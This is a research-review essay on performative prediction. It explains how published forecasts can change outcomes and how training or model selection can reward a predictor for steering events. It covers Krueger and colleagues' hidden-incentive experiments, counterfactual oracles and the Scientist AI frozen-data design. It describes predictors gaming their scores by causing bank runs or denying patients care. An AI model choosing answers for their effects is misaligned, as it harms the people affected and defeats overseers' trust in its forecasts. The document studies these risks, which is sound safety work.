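# Frozen data and unread answers: two ways to stop a predictor from learning to influence what it predicts

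## How can a prediction change the thing it predicts?

A performative prediction is a prediction whose publication changes the outcome it is about. A news report that oil will cost 20 dollars more next week can be performative, since readers may buy at once and drive the price past the forecast. A forecast of rain is not performative, because it has no effect on the weather. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give both examples in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, following Yuval Noah Harari's book *Sapiens*. Most forecasts about people, prices or elections can also change their outcomes, because the people concerned can read them.

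Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, start the history of this problem with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would lead people to act in ways that made it wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied that a published forecast can in principle still come true if the forecaster allows for the reaction to it. Machine learning researchers ignored the problem until 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues built a theory of performative prediction. Textbooks had assumed that a model cannot affect the process that generates its data.

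A predictor is a system that outputs probabilities or estimates and takes no other action, such as placing orders or prescribing drugs. It can affect the world only through the people and machines that read its answers. This becomes possible at deployment, the moment from which they read the answers and may act on them. AI safety researchers have long been interested in such systems because an AI that only answers questions looks easier to contain than one that acts. But Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that the answers themselves still affect the world, even if the containment is otherwise perfect.

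### A forecast of mask sales

Suppose an agency publishes a forecast each morning of how many face masks a city's shops will sell that day. When it publishes nothing, the shops sell 10,000. When it publishes a figure, some readers take it as a sign of coming shortage and buy extra, and the higher the figure, the more they buy. With p for the published forecast and y for sales, both in thousands,

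y = 10 + 0.5p.

The 10 is demand in a city without a forecast, and the 0.5 is the strength of the reaction, so each extra thousand masks in the forecast leads people to buy five hundred more. The example is invented, but its form is standard. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) uses the same form, a base plus a constant times the prediction, to study how large a model's errors are when the predictions in circulation change.

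An analyst with perfect records from the days before the forecasts began would predict 10. If she publishes that forecast, the shops sell 15. She was right about the underlying demand, but her forecast is off by 5. This gap is own-effect error, which arises when publishing a prediction changes the outcome.

| Published forecast (thousands) | Sales (thousands) | Sales minus forecast |
|---|---|---|
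| none | 10 | – |
| 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 25 | −5 |

A prediction is self-consistent, or in mathematical language a fixed point of the reaction, if it is still correct after people have reacted to it. Here it must satisfy p = 10 + 0.5p, and the only solution is p = 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20. Half of those 20,000 sales happen because of the forecast. So 10 is accurate for a city where nobody reads the forecast, and 20 for a city where everybody does.

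A prediction is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes it come true, and self-defeating if publishing it makes it fail. In the example, the same reaction by shoppers makes the forecast of 20 self-fulfilling and the forecast of 10 self-defeating. The forecast of 10 would have been right if it had not been published.

There may be no self-consistent prediction, or there may be several. The argument from the 1950s gives a mild condition under which at least one exists. Suppose that sales must lie between 0 and 40 and respond to the forecast without jumps. Sales cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 40, so for some forecast in that range, sales equal the forecast. If sales can jump, there may be no such forecast. Suppose the city rations masks whenever the forecast exceeds 12, and sells 8 under rationing and 15 otherwise. Any forecast up to 12 then leads to sales of 15 and any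 higher one leads to sales of 8, so no published forecast can be right. For a shaky bank, two opposite forecasts can both be self-consistent. A forecast that the bank will survive keeps depositors calm, and it survives. A forecast of collapse leads them to withdraw their money, and it collapses. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one forecast to the other.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write the condition for an AI predictor as

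q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

Q(y | x) is the probability the predictor gives to statement y in context x, and Q̃(y | x) is the answer its operators release. The "do" marks an intervention in which somebody sets the released answer to q and the effects follow. The equation holds when the predictor would still give q after taking those effects into account. Bengio and colleagues, too, allow for several solutions or none.

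### Cases on record

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues list examples from earlier research. A bank sets an applicant's interest rate based on its judgement of their creditworthiness, and the rate changes the applicant's finances. House-price estimates on the property site Zillow affect what houses sell for. In hospitals, changing the outcome is often the purpose of the prediction, because doctors want a risk score so they can treat patients differently.

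Patients who remain in a coma after cardiac arrest are a stark medical example. Doctors test how badly the brain is damaged, and if the outlook is poor, they and the family may decide to end life support. *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest* reports that withdrawing treatment because of a predicted poor neurological outcome is the most common cause of death in care after resuscitation. In the hospital cohort of *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, doctors stopped life support for most to nearly all patients with a poor or very likely poor prognosis, and almost all deaths from brain injury followed such a decision.

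None of this shows that the prognoses were wrong. Many of these patients would have died or never woken anyway, and *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts those predictions as self-fulfilling too, because acting on them still determined how the patient died. But the records look the same whether or not a poor prognosis was correct, so nobody can learn from a mistaken one, as *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* observes. One large study of the European prognostic guideline found no false alarms when any two tests pointed to a poor outcome, but that result is hard to interpret wherever doctors act on the same tests. Better evidence comes from places where law, culture or religion rules out withdrawing treatment, because the prediction does much less there to bring about the death.

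An alert that works does the reverse, making the outcome it predicts less likely. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* followed 35,627 admissions to general wards over a year, during which software raised a high-risk alert for 2,906 patients. Clinicians reassessed or treated 1,409 of these patients within 24 hours, and 1.06% of that group had a cardiac arrest on the ward, against 2.07% of the others. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 31 patients. Clinicians also chose which patients to respond to, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed. If the effect is real, though, some of the alerts were self-defeating, because they led clinicians to prevent the arrests they warned of. Balcarcel and colleagues call such a model a victim of its own success. Its warnings will seem exaggerated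 when compared with what happened next, and more so the better clinicians respond.

Self-fulfilling predictions can instead make a harmful model look successful. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) work out when this happens in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their main example, which is hypothetical, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and reserves the therapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The patients who would have benefited now go without and die sooner, while the model ranks patients by survival at least as well as before, so it passes the hospital's monitoring.

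The general result covers a simple setting in which one yes-or-no feature divides patients into two groups and the hospital used to treat everyone. If the treatment helps both groups but the new rule gives it only to the group with the better outlook, the group that loses it does worse, yet the model's ranking accuracy cannot fall after deployment. Doctors do use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients with a bad predicted outcome, though van Amsterdam and colleagues do not claim that this score has harmed anyone.

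They also prove that a model that is well calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment is useless for making decisions. (A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the events to which it gives a 30% probability happen.) The mask forecast shows why. Sales are 10 without publication, so a forecast that was right both with and without publication would have to be 10, and sales would stay at 10 only if no shopper reacted. A self-consistent forecast is also not necessarily a good one to publish. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always efficiently find predictions that shape outcomes and remain calibrated, but adds that such predictions are not always desirable.

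### Learning from a fixed record and learning from one's own effects

Training a predictor means adjusting it until its answers score well on questions whose outcomes are known. The natural choice of score is a proper scoring rule, whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true belief, provided the report does not change the outcome. A common example is the negative of the squared error. If a forecaster thinks sales are equally likely to be 5 or 15, reporting 10 gives an expected score of −25, the highest possible, while reporting 15 gives −50.

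Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general recipe for scoring a report o against an outcome F. Take any strictly convex curve g, one that bends upward everywhere, and let the score be g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). This is the height, at F, of the straight line that touches the curve at o. Because the line is straight, the expected score is its height at the average outcome E(F). The line lies below the curve everywhere except at o, so the expected score is at most g(E(F)), and it reaches that value only when o equals E(F).

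All of this leans on the proviso that the report leaves F alone. Where the outcomes come from decides whether that holds.

Suppose the agency trains a predictor on sales records from before its first forecast, and the predictor learns to predict 10. Its answers during training cannot change those records, so it can improve its score only by describing them more accurately. Because the records are fixed, it also receives no correction after deployment. When it publishes 10 and the shops sell 15, the error never enters its training.

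Now suppose instead that the agency adds each day's sales to the training data. The newest rows show 15 because the predictor answered 10. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this as a cycle in which a deployed model influences the environment that generates the model's next training data. Balcarcel and colleagues give a made-up example of a model that estimates survival for patients with severe lung failure. It gives those who have had a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. The hospital offers an artificial-lung treatment only above 10%, so these patients go without it and die. The model's next version, trained on those deaths, puts their chance at 0%. An answer can score well by describing the world or by altering it, so training may favour steering, which is choosing an answer for its effect instead of for its accuracy about what would happen without that effect.

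A fixed record is also distorted, because it contains the effects of decisions that people were already making. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) discusses a model, based on a study from Pittsburgh, in which a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthmatics did better because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the score to decide whom to admit, they would have sent asthmatics home, and the prediction of low risk would have been wrong. Training on old data did not prevent that error; it only keeps the predictor's own answers from shaping the outcomes used to train it.

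Two proposals try to secure that separation for AI predictors. Bengio and colleagues would train only on frozen data, a training set that the developers fix before deployment and do not extend during the training run, so that no consequence of a published answer feeds back into training. Armstrong and O'Rourke would hide a small random share of the answers from everyone and score the predictor on those alone. This makes it a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. How well does each remedy keep a predictor from learning to influence what it predicts? How much less accurate and up to date does each make the predictor? Does the protection last once the developers want to train on newer data, from a world that the predictor's answers have already changed?

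## When does training teach a predictor to steer events?

A predictor steers events only when it aims to influence them, meaning that the likely effect of an answer is part of why it gives that answer. Its answers can influence events even if nothing in its training rewards the influence. The mask agency's first forecast raised sales by 5,000 masks, but its predictor had learned only from old records, so its training didn't reward it for the increase. Training can also reward influence without the predictor learning to seek it.

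Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, introduced terms to separate rewarding a behaviour from producing it. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. Their example is a news site that scores its recommendation software on how well it predicts clicks. If some readers are easier to predict than others, the software could raise its score by driving the less predictable ones away, so the incentive is present. Whether the software learns to do this depends on how the developers train it.

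### A bank with two accurate forecasts

Suppose a newspaper publishes a predictor's estimate of the probability that a bank will fail this year. If the estimate is below 50%, or if the newspaper publishes nothing, depositors leave their money in the bank and it fails 20% of the time. If the estimate is 50% or higher, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. The predictor makes estimates for a long series of such banks, so it can learn from the results.

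Log loss, a common way to score such estimates, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A forecast of 20% scores 1.61 nats if the bank fails and 0.22 if it survives. Since the bank fails one time in five, the average is 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.8 × 0.22 = 0.50. A forecast of 99% scores 0.01 nats if the bank fails and 4.61 if it survives, which averages 0.06 if the bank fails 99% of the time.

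| Published risk | How often the bank then fails | Expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.54 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.59 |
| 60% | 99% | 0.51 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 |

Both 20% and 99% are self-consistent forecasts of the bank run, so a forecaster could truthfully publish either. But anyone who picks predictors by their accuracy after publication will pick the one that publishes 99%, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict than an uncertain one and the score does not count the harm to the bank.

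Changing the scoring rule does not help much. With squared error, the two forecasts have losses of 0.16 and 0.01. Under the general recipe in the previous section, an honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against the event's probability, curves upward everywhere, so it is highest at a probability of 0 or 1. Hudson (2025) concludes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that these rules reward a forecaster for making outcomes more extreme, and gives as the worst case that dead people are more predictable than living ones.

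The best-scoring forecast may not even be accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank whose depositors react gradually. If the newspaper publishes a probability p of a run, the run happens with probability

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

This makes 10%, 60% and 90% self-consistent, but a forecast of about 97% has a lower expected log loss than any of them. Its loss is 0.25 nats, against 0.33 at either 10% or 90%, although the run then happens only about 94% of the time. The forecaster exaggerates slightly because doing so makes the run more certain, which lowers the loss by more than the error raises it. This effect doesn't appear with the newspaper's first bank, because that bank's failure rate is flat on each side of the 50% threshold. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that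 if the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, like the gradual bank's, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it lies at the very edge of the possible range.

### Why ordinary training need not find the run

Most machine-learning predictors learn by gradient descent. After each question, the training software works out which small change to the model would have lowered the loss on the recorded outcome, and makes that change. If a bank failed, a higher estimate of its chance of failing would have scored better, so training raises the estimate a little. The calculation treats the outcome as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that a higher estimate would itself have made failure more likely.

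The omission is easy to see in the slope of the expected loss. With f(p) as the failure rate that follows a published estimate p, the expected log loss is −f(p) ln p − (1 − f(p)) ln(1 − p), and its slope is

(p − f(p)) / (p(1 − p)) + f′(p) ln((1 − p)/p).

The first term measures how far the estimate is from the failure rate that followed it. The second measures how the estimate changes that rate and how that affects the score. One-step training on observed outcomes uses only the first term, so it moves the estimate towards the failure rate just observed. That term is zero when p = f(p), so training stops at a self-consistent prediction.

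A predictor that starts by publishing 10% for the newspaper's bank will therefore drift up to 20% and stay there, with a loss of 0.50, even though publishing 99% would give a loss of 0.06. If it starts at 60%, almost every bank will fail and its prediction will climb to 99%. The starting point determines which prediction it reaches, and training never compares their losses. So ordinary training can still accidentally produce a predictor that causes bank runs. With the gradual depositors, the same process moves away from 60% in either direction and settles at 10% or 90%, never at the exaggerated 97%. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude more generally that repeated gradient descent leads to predictions that are self-consistent or close to it.

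Sometimes such training never reaches a stable estimate. Hudson imagines an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. One type of patient dies 90% of the time without the extra care and 20% of the time with it. If the estimate is below the threshold, most of these patients die, so training pushes it up. Once it passes 70%, they get the care and most of them live, so training pushes it down again. The estimate wavers around the threshold, and the patients get the care some of the time. A predictor that chose its answer for the best expected score would report exactly 70%, the highest estimate at which patients don't get the care, and 90% of them would die. Its expected loss would be 0.44 nats, against 1.03 for an estimate just over the threshold.

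Hudson also tested the effect of putting the missing second term back. Small neural networks predicted the results of eight possible actions for a simulated user, who was more likely to take actions with better predicted results. Hudson let the gradient run through the user's choice, so that training could improve the score by changing what the user did. Accuracy on the actions the user took rose more than under the other training methods. Accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and from that point the user's benefit stopped growing. In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that already steered and removed this part of the gradient, which is roughly what training on historical data would do, and the steering declined. Training two predictors to compete for accuracy, the joint scoring rule in the paper's title, reduced it faster. These results show that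 the second term is enough to produce steering in a toy world, but not that the term would appear by itself, since Hudson wrote it into the training.

### Four ways steering can arise anyway

Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor might come to steer although no gradient runs through the effects of its answers.

A predictor may search over possible answers and choose the one with the best expected score. Its developers might build the search in, or the model might learn to do it during training. Asked about the newspaper's bank, such a predictor would work out how depositors respond to 20% and to 99%, compare the expected losses of 0.50 and 0.06 nats, and answer 99%. Any good forecaster of financial events needs to know how depositors respond, but using that knowledge to choose the answer is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues build their whole proposal on this distinction: a predictor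 may forecast what its own published answers would cause, so long as nothing selects it for causing some results instead of others.

Selecting among many models can also reward influence. Suppose developers run ten copies of a predictor, each in a different country with its own newspaper and banks. Because the copies start from different random points, seven settle on a 20% chance of a bank run and three on 99%. After a year the developers keep the three most accurate copies, and all three are ones that announce runs. Each copy learned by ordinary gradient descent, and none calculated how depositors would behave. The reward for influence came entirely from the developers' choice of which copies to keep. A company does the same thing on a smaller scale when it saves several versions of one model and keeps whichever proved most accurate after release.

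Selection has this effect only if the developers judge each candidate on outcomes that its own answers changed. If one newspaper publishes a forecast of 20% and the developers score all ten copies on the same banks, the copies that say 99% have an average loss of 3.69 nats, and the developers eliminate them immediately.

Economic competition can select for steering even when no developer does. If clients buy forecasts from the agency with the best record, and its forecasts reach enough depositors to move them, an agency that announces runs will gain clients at the expense of one that keeps depositors calm. Hudson also classes this as selection. Other markets select for steering less strongly. Oesterheld and colleagues find that prediction markets, where traders bet on what will happen, lead to forecasts that are self-consistent or nearly so. For the gradual depositors, that would rule out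 the exaggerated 97% but still allow the self-fulfilling 90%.

The third route begins with a predictor that learned only from historical data. Its answers could not change recorded outcomes, so the rule "report how likely the event is" and the rule "give the answer that will score best" produced the same answers in training, and we cannot distinguish them with any amount of historical data. After deployment the rules give different answers. For the newspaper's bank, the first gives 20% and the second 99%. The earlier preprint, *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), adds that the model must know that it can now influence the outcome. This route is an argument about what a model might have learned, and neither version tests it, because the steering in Hudson's experiments came from the gradient. It still matters a great deal here because a predictor trained on frozen data starts from this position.

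Hudson's last route is that developers might build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updating. The reasoning about the missing term would not apply to those models, and each new method would have to be examined separately.

### Krueger and colleagues' experiments

By 2020 it was common to train a group of models side by side and copy the best. Krueger and colleagues asked whether this alone could make a learner exploit its own influence. They called a change that an algorithm causes in its own data "auto-induced distributional shift". They focused on population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. After a set number of steps, the software replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate.

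The simplest test was a prediction problem with no inputs. At each step the learner guessed two random numbers, both with an average of zero, and its loss was the squared error. The right guess was zero for both. But whenever the learner guessed more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number lost all its randomness at the next step. A slightly wrong guess at one step therefore made the next step easier to predict. Learners trained with plain gradient descent still guessed zero. With population-based training and a large group of learners, guesses for the second number often rose, so the learners gave up some immediate accuracy for easier predictions later.

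The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to care only about the current round, which should make it defect. It almost always did, but when they added population-based training, it often learned to cooperate. Larger groups and more frequent copying made this more likely.

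They expected the copying to matter because it evaluates learners over a longer period than the learners use to evaluate themselves. But cooperation also appeared when the software copied after every single step, which that explanation does not cover. Their worked example gives another explanation. In a group of cooperators, one agent that switches to defection gains half a point, and the software copies it. In the next round it faces its own earlier defection, falls to the bottom of the group, and is replaced. Defection cannot take over because an agent that defects now has usually defected before, which lowers its score. Selection responds to this correlation between an agent's current action and the situation its earlier actions created.

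The same correlation could mislead a learner without any selection. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action. The agent mostly repeated its previous action, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated the step before as well. It then credited the present move with the benefit of the earlier one. In 10 of 30 runs it ended up cooperating most of the time. This happened only with a contrived start, in which the agent was given one invented memory of defecting with a bad result. Otherwise it always learned to defect.

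A third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in similar ones, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. A small neural network learned to predict clicks. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner. It also changed readers' interests faster and further, and the mix of readers faster. The audience usually shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. But population-based training increased the change only among fairly accurate predictors. Below about 60% accuracy, learners trained this way caused less change than ordinary ones.

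Krueger and colleagues also tested a fix they called context swapping. They gave each learner its own copy of the environment and rotated the learners among the copies at every step, so when a learner made its environment easier to predict, the next learner there got the benefit. In the two small tests, this brought the unwanted behaviour close to the level without selection, although with ten learners and copying after every step, cooperation still appeared as much as 20% of the time. On the simulated news site, it did not slow the drift, and it hampered learning for the models without selection. They think the method is poorly suited to that setting because the copies of the site diverge, so the best recommendation in one is no longer the best in another.

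The experiments used toy worlds designed to give the learner an opportunity for influence. The news-site results also held only under certain settings, for instance when the mix of readers could change faster than their interests. The experiments showed that a learner can pass a test of this kind and then fail it when developers change how they choose among models, even though the score and the data stay the same. Later work supports part of this account. Oesterheld and colleagues found that repeated gradient descent ends at or near self-consistent predictions, which fits the good behaviour of the plain learners. Hudson cites the 2020 experiments as the example of steering through selection, but tested steering through the gradient instead. Neither repeated the selection experiments with larger models, so how strongly selection would act on a modern system remains a guess.

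### The link each remedy cuts

Training rewards influence only if people read an answer, their reaction changes the outcome, the outcome affects the score, and the score changes the predictor or decides which version is kept.

When the training data is frozen, a forecast that causes a bank run can't be scored on it in that training run, because the bank run never enters the data. Bengio and colleagues build this into their definitions by allowing only causal models in which no deployed answer can cause any observation in the training set. They also forbid developers from choosing between saved versions of the predictor based on their results after deployment, because that choice could favor versions that steer events. They call training that meets such conditions consequence-invariant.

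The counterfactual oracle is still scored on outcomes, but it breaks the feedback loop earlier, by keeping the scored answers from readers. Its score comes only from banks whose depositors saw no forecast, and 20% of these fail whatever the predictor answered. For these banks, a forecast of 20% has an average loss of 0.50 nats and a forecast of 99% has an average loss of 3.69, so announcing a run no longer lowers the loss.

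## What does training only on data from before deployment guarantee?

Freezing the training data keeps the effects of a predictor's answers out of its score. It is less obvious what this guarantees about the finished predictor, because people will still read its answers and react to them. The most developed attempt to answer this question is the Scientist AI, a design by LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

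The design centres on a predictor that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, to which the predictor might assign a probability of 0.05. Bengio and colleagues make the formal argument that such a predictor is safe. They use "theorem" and "proposition" only for results that follow deductively from their definitions and requirements. They label anything that rests on empirical or intuitive grounds a claim, an argument or an assumption, and much of the safety case rests on such grounds.

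### Fixed data and a fixed target

The developers collect a data set D_n of n records and close it before training starts. Every record has to be true, but most available text consists of things people have said, which may be false. So the developers first rewrite the text. They enter measurements, program outputs and mathematical proofs as facts, and everything else as a report that somebody said something, with the source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes a record that the society's FAQ said so in 2025. That record is true whether or not the Earth accelerates upward, and the predictor has to estimate the truth of the claim itself from all the other evidence.

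The predictor's target is

P_n = P_0(· | D_n).

P_0 is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. It covers a huge range of causal models, which are programs that specify how some events cause others, and it might give more weight to shorter programs. The bar means "given", so P_n is the prior after updating on the records with Bayes' rule.

Suppose the prior allows only two models of a weak bank about which nobody publishes a forecast. In one model such banks fail 20% of the time, in the other 50%, and each model starts with a probability of one half. The data record ten of these banks, two of which failed. That sequence of outcomes has a probability of 0.0067 under the 20% model and 0.0010 under the 50% model, so the 20% model now has a probability of 0.87. The target for the next such bank is 0.87 × 0.2 + 0.13 × 0.5, or about 24%. This number depends only on the prior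 and the ten records. If the newspaper later prints a 99% forecast of failure and banks start collapsing, the target for a bank without a forecast stays at 24% until the developers train again on a larger data set.

Under Bengio and colleagues' causal rule, no answer from the predictor trained on D_n may help bring about a record in that data set, even indirectly. Time order guarantees this if the developers close the data set before releasing any answers. If they released answers halfway through training and added the results, every model available to the predictor would omit the feedback that had shaped its data. The rule also doesn't remove the effects of other people's forecasts or older systems from the records, such as the low death rate of the asthmatics whom hospitals had sent straight to intensive care.

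### What the developers may not reward

Training lowers an error measure J, which must be zero if the predictor's answers match P_n on every question and positive otherwise. Requirement 3.36 bans any signal that "rewards, penalizes, ranks, or selects" a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. The ban covers J, the rule for updating the model, and the choice between saved versions.

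The rule against rewarding a prediction for its consequences covers consequences that happened, that someone predicted, or that someone merely wanted. Developers therefore may not reward a forecast even for keeping depositors calm, because rewarding a good outcome would still teach the predictor to choose answers for their effects.

The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. Training can penalise it for answering that publishing a 99% forecast would leave the bank's risk of failure at 20%, because the risk is higher under P_n, but training cannot penalise it for the bank failures themselves. One way to keep these two kinds of penalty separate is to split J into a part that fits beliefs about the past to the data and a part that extends those beliefs to the future, and to stop errors in the second part from altering the first. Bengio and colleagues think this is enough to satisfy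 Requirement 3.36, but they have not analysed whether it satisfies the stricter formal condition described below.

The design doesn't allow training to aim at safe outcomes, so it leaves safety to a separate program, the scaffold, which decides what to release. LawZero imagines a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. The scaffold then has the predictor estimate how likely a harmful event is if the user sees that figure, and how likely it is if the user sees nothing. Release carries a 30% risk of harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer. The scaffold also chooses between forecasts when several are self-consistent. For the newspaper's bank, it could pick 20% over 99% because a run does more harm. The scaffold therefore still chooses between outcomes, but it does so by written criteria that people can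 audit.

### Shuffling the future

Requirement 3.36 restricts what developers do. Bengio and colleagues also define a property called consequence-invariance, which describes a predictor with no stake in the future solely by the answers it would give.

Take all the ways the world could turn out, and swap some futures for others. The swap must be reversible, it must leave the past untouched, and each future must trade places with one that has the same prior probability. Relabelling every future coin flip, heads for tails, is a swap of this kind. Write σ for the swap, so that σy is what the statement y becomes under it. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such swap,

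Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x).

If two futures differ only in ways that don't affect their prior probability, the predictor must treat them alike, because neither the prior nor the data could explain favouring one over the other.

The target P_n has this property, and the proof is short. By the definition of conditional probability,

P_n(σy | σx) = P_0(σy, σx, D_n) / P_0(σx, D_n).

The swap doesn't change the past, and the data are all from the past, so σD_n = D_n. The numerator is therefore the prior probability of the swapped version of "y, x and D_n", and the denominator is that of the swapped version of "x and D_n". Swapping never changes a prior probability, so the fraction equals P_0(y, x, D_n) / P_0(x, D_n), which is P_n(y | x). This proves that the predictor is invariant, but not that it is accurate, since a predictor that answers 50% to everything is also invariant.

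The paper's main example is a marker that moves along the whole numbers, one step left or right at a time. The predictor publishes the probability that the next step goes right, and the marker then goes right with that probability, limited to the range from 1/4 to 3/4. Every forecast from 25% to 75% is therefore self-consistent. Scoring the predictor on the outcomes would push its forecasts to 25% or 75%, because a forecast at either end has an expected log loss of 0.56 nats, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%.

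Suppose a predictor steers the marker to position 10 by publishing a 75% chance of a step right whenever the marker is left of 10 and a 25% chance whenever it is right of 10. All of these forecasts are correct, so checking accuracy would not reveal the steering. But swapping left and right around 0 preserves the prior if the prior treats all possible published answers as equally likely. In that case, an invariant predictor must give a step right from −5 the same probability as a step left from 5. The steering predictor is not invariant, because it gives these steps probabilities of 75% and 25%, since both positions are left of 10.

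Bengio and colleagues state two limits to the example. First, position 0 is its own mirror image, so a predictor that publishes 75% when the marker is left of 0 and 25% when it is right of 0 passes the test while holding the marker near 0. If the marker instead moves around a circle from a random starting point, no position is special, and an invariant predictor cannot drive it to a particular one. Second, the protection depends on how many swaps turn the favoured outcome into a different one, and on whether questions of limited length can describe the alternatives. They call this second caveat critical but do not analyse it.

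This caveat matters for the newspaper's bank. A run and a calm year are not symmetric, because a published 20% leads to failure one time in five and a published 99% leads to failure nearly always. No obvious swap exchanges the two outcomes while preserving every probability, so consequence-invariance does little to stop a predictor from favouring the run. Most outcomes that people care about are asymmetric in this way.

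A real network will also break the symmetry through ordinary uneven errors, and a randomly initialised one almost certainly will. So the paper instead requires the training process to be invariant, meaning that each update must treat a predictor and its swapped version alike. The paper concedes that this is hard to test or certify from a system's answers, and it leaves open exactly how invariance relates to Requirement 3.36. But it does argue that J cannot be invariant if it prefers one of two equally accurate predictors for bringing about a favoured outcome, because J's preference would have to flip if the favoured and unfavoured outcomes were swapped.

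### The bound on dangerous predictors

The network starts with random weights, which make it too incoherent to pursue anything, and it trains towards a target that has no preferences. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the project, identifies the difficulty as the risk that the network might acquire goals by accident between these two points. The theorem in the July paper is about this middle part of training.

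The designers first name a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers through the scaffold raises the log-odds of H by more than a threshold, A_safe, compared with never answering. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). A threshold of 0.7, for example, would allow the chance of H to rise from 1% to about 2%.

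Next, sort all possible predictors into bands by their error J, so that the predictors in one band are about equally close to the target. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, counted among networks with random starting weights. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within any band. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

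Suppose at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band. If training can raise that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training can raise the share a billionfold, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

The chance of a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, weighted by how likely training is to be in each. In every band, the dangerous share is at most C_bad times its starting value, and the starting value is at most R_shell, so the average is at most C_bad × R_shell. Bengio and colleagues say the theorem is just algebra once one grants that C_bad exists. The strength of the bound depends on the size of the two factors, and they write that neither is directly computable in practice.

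They argue that R_shell is small because causing the harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the harm is that the chatbot gradually makes 100 healthy users severely ill. Suppose this takes 100 wrongly approved replies per user, and one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10 to the power −20,000. They add that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the 1% is only illustrative.

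An appendix gives a geometric version of the same argument. Suppose a band has a million independent directions in which a predictor can be wrong, 10,000 of them matter to the harm, and a predictor is dangerous only if at least half of its total squared error falls on those 10,000. If errors point in random directions, the harmful share averages 1%, and the chance that it reaches half is less than e^(−800,000). According to the appendix, though, this advantage can collapse if the network can vary in the harmful directions without changing J much.

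For C_bad, the argument is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards danger, so only accidental correlations could concentrate training on dangerous predictors. Such correlations are hard to rule out in advance. R_shell is also hard to measure. Networks with random weights are almost never accurate, so there are hardly any starting networks to count in the low-error bands, where a useful predictor has to end up.

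### Does the predictor stay indifferent once people read it?

Hudson objected that a predictor trained only on old records may have learned to give whatever answer will score best, and that this would show only after deployment. Bengio and colleagues consider a similar objection, that training could produce a network that internally pursues a goal the training signal never rewarded.

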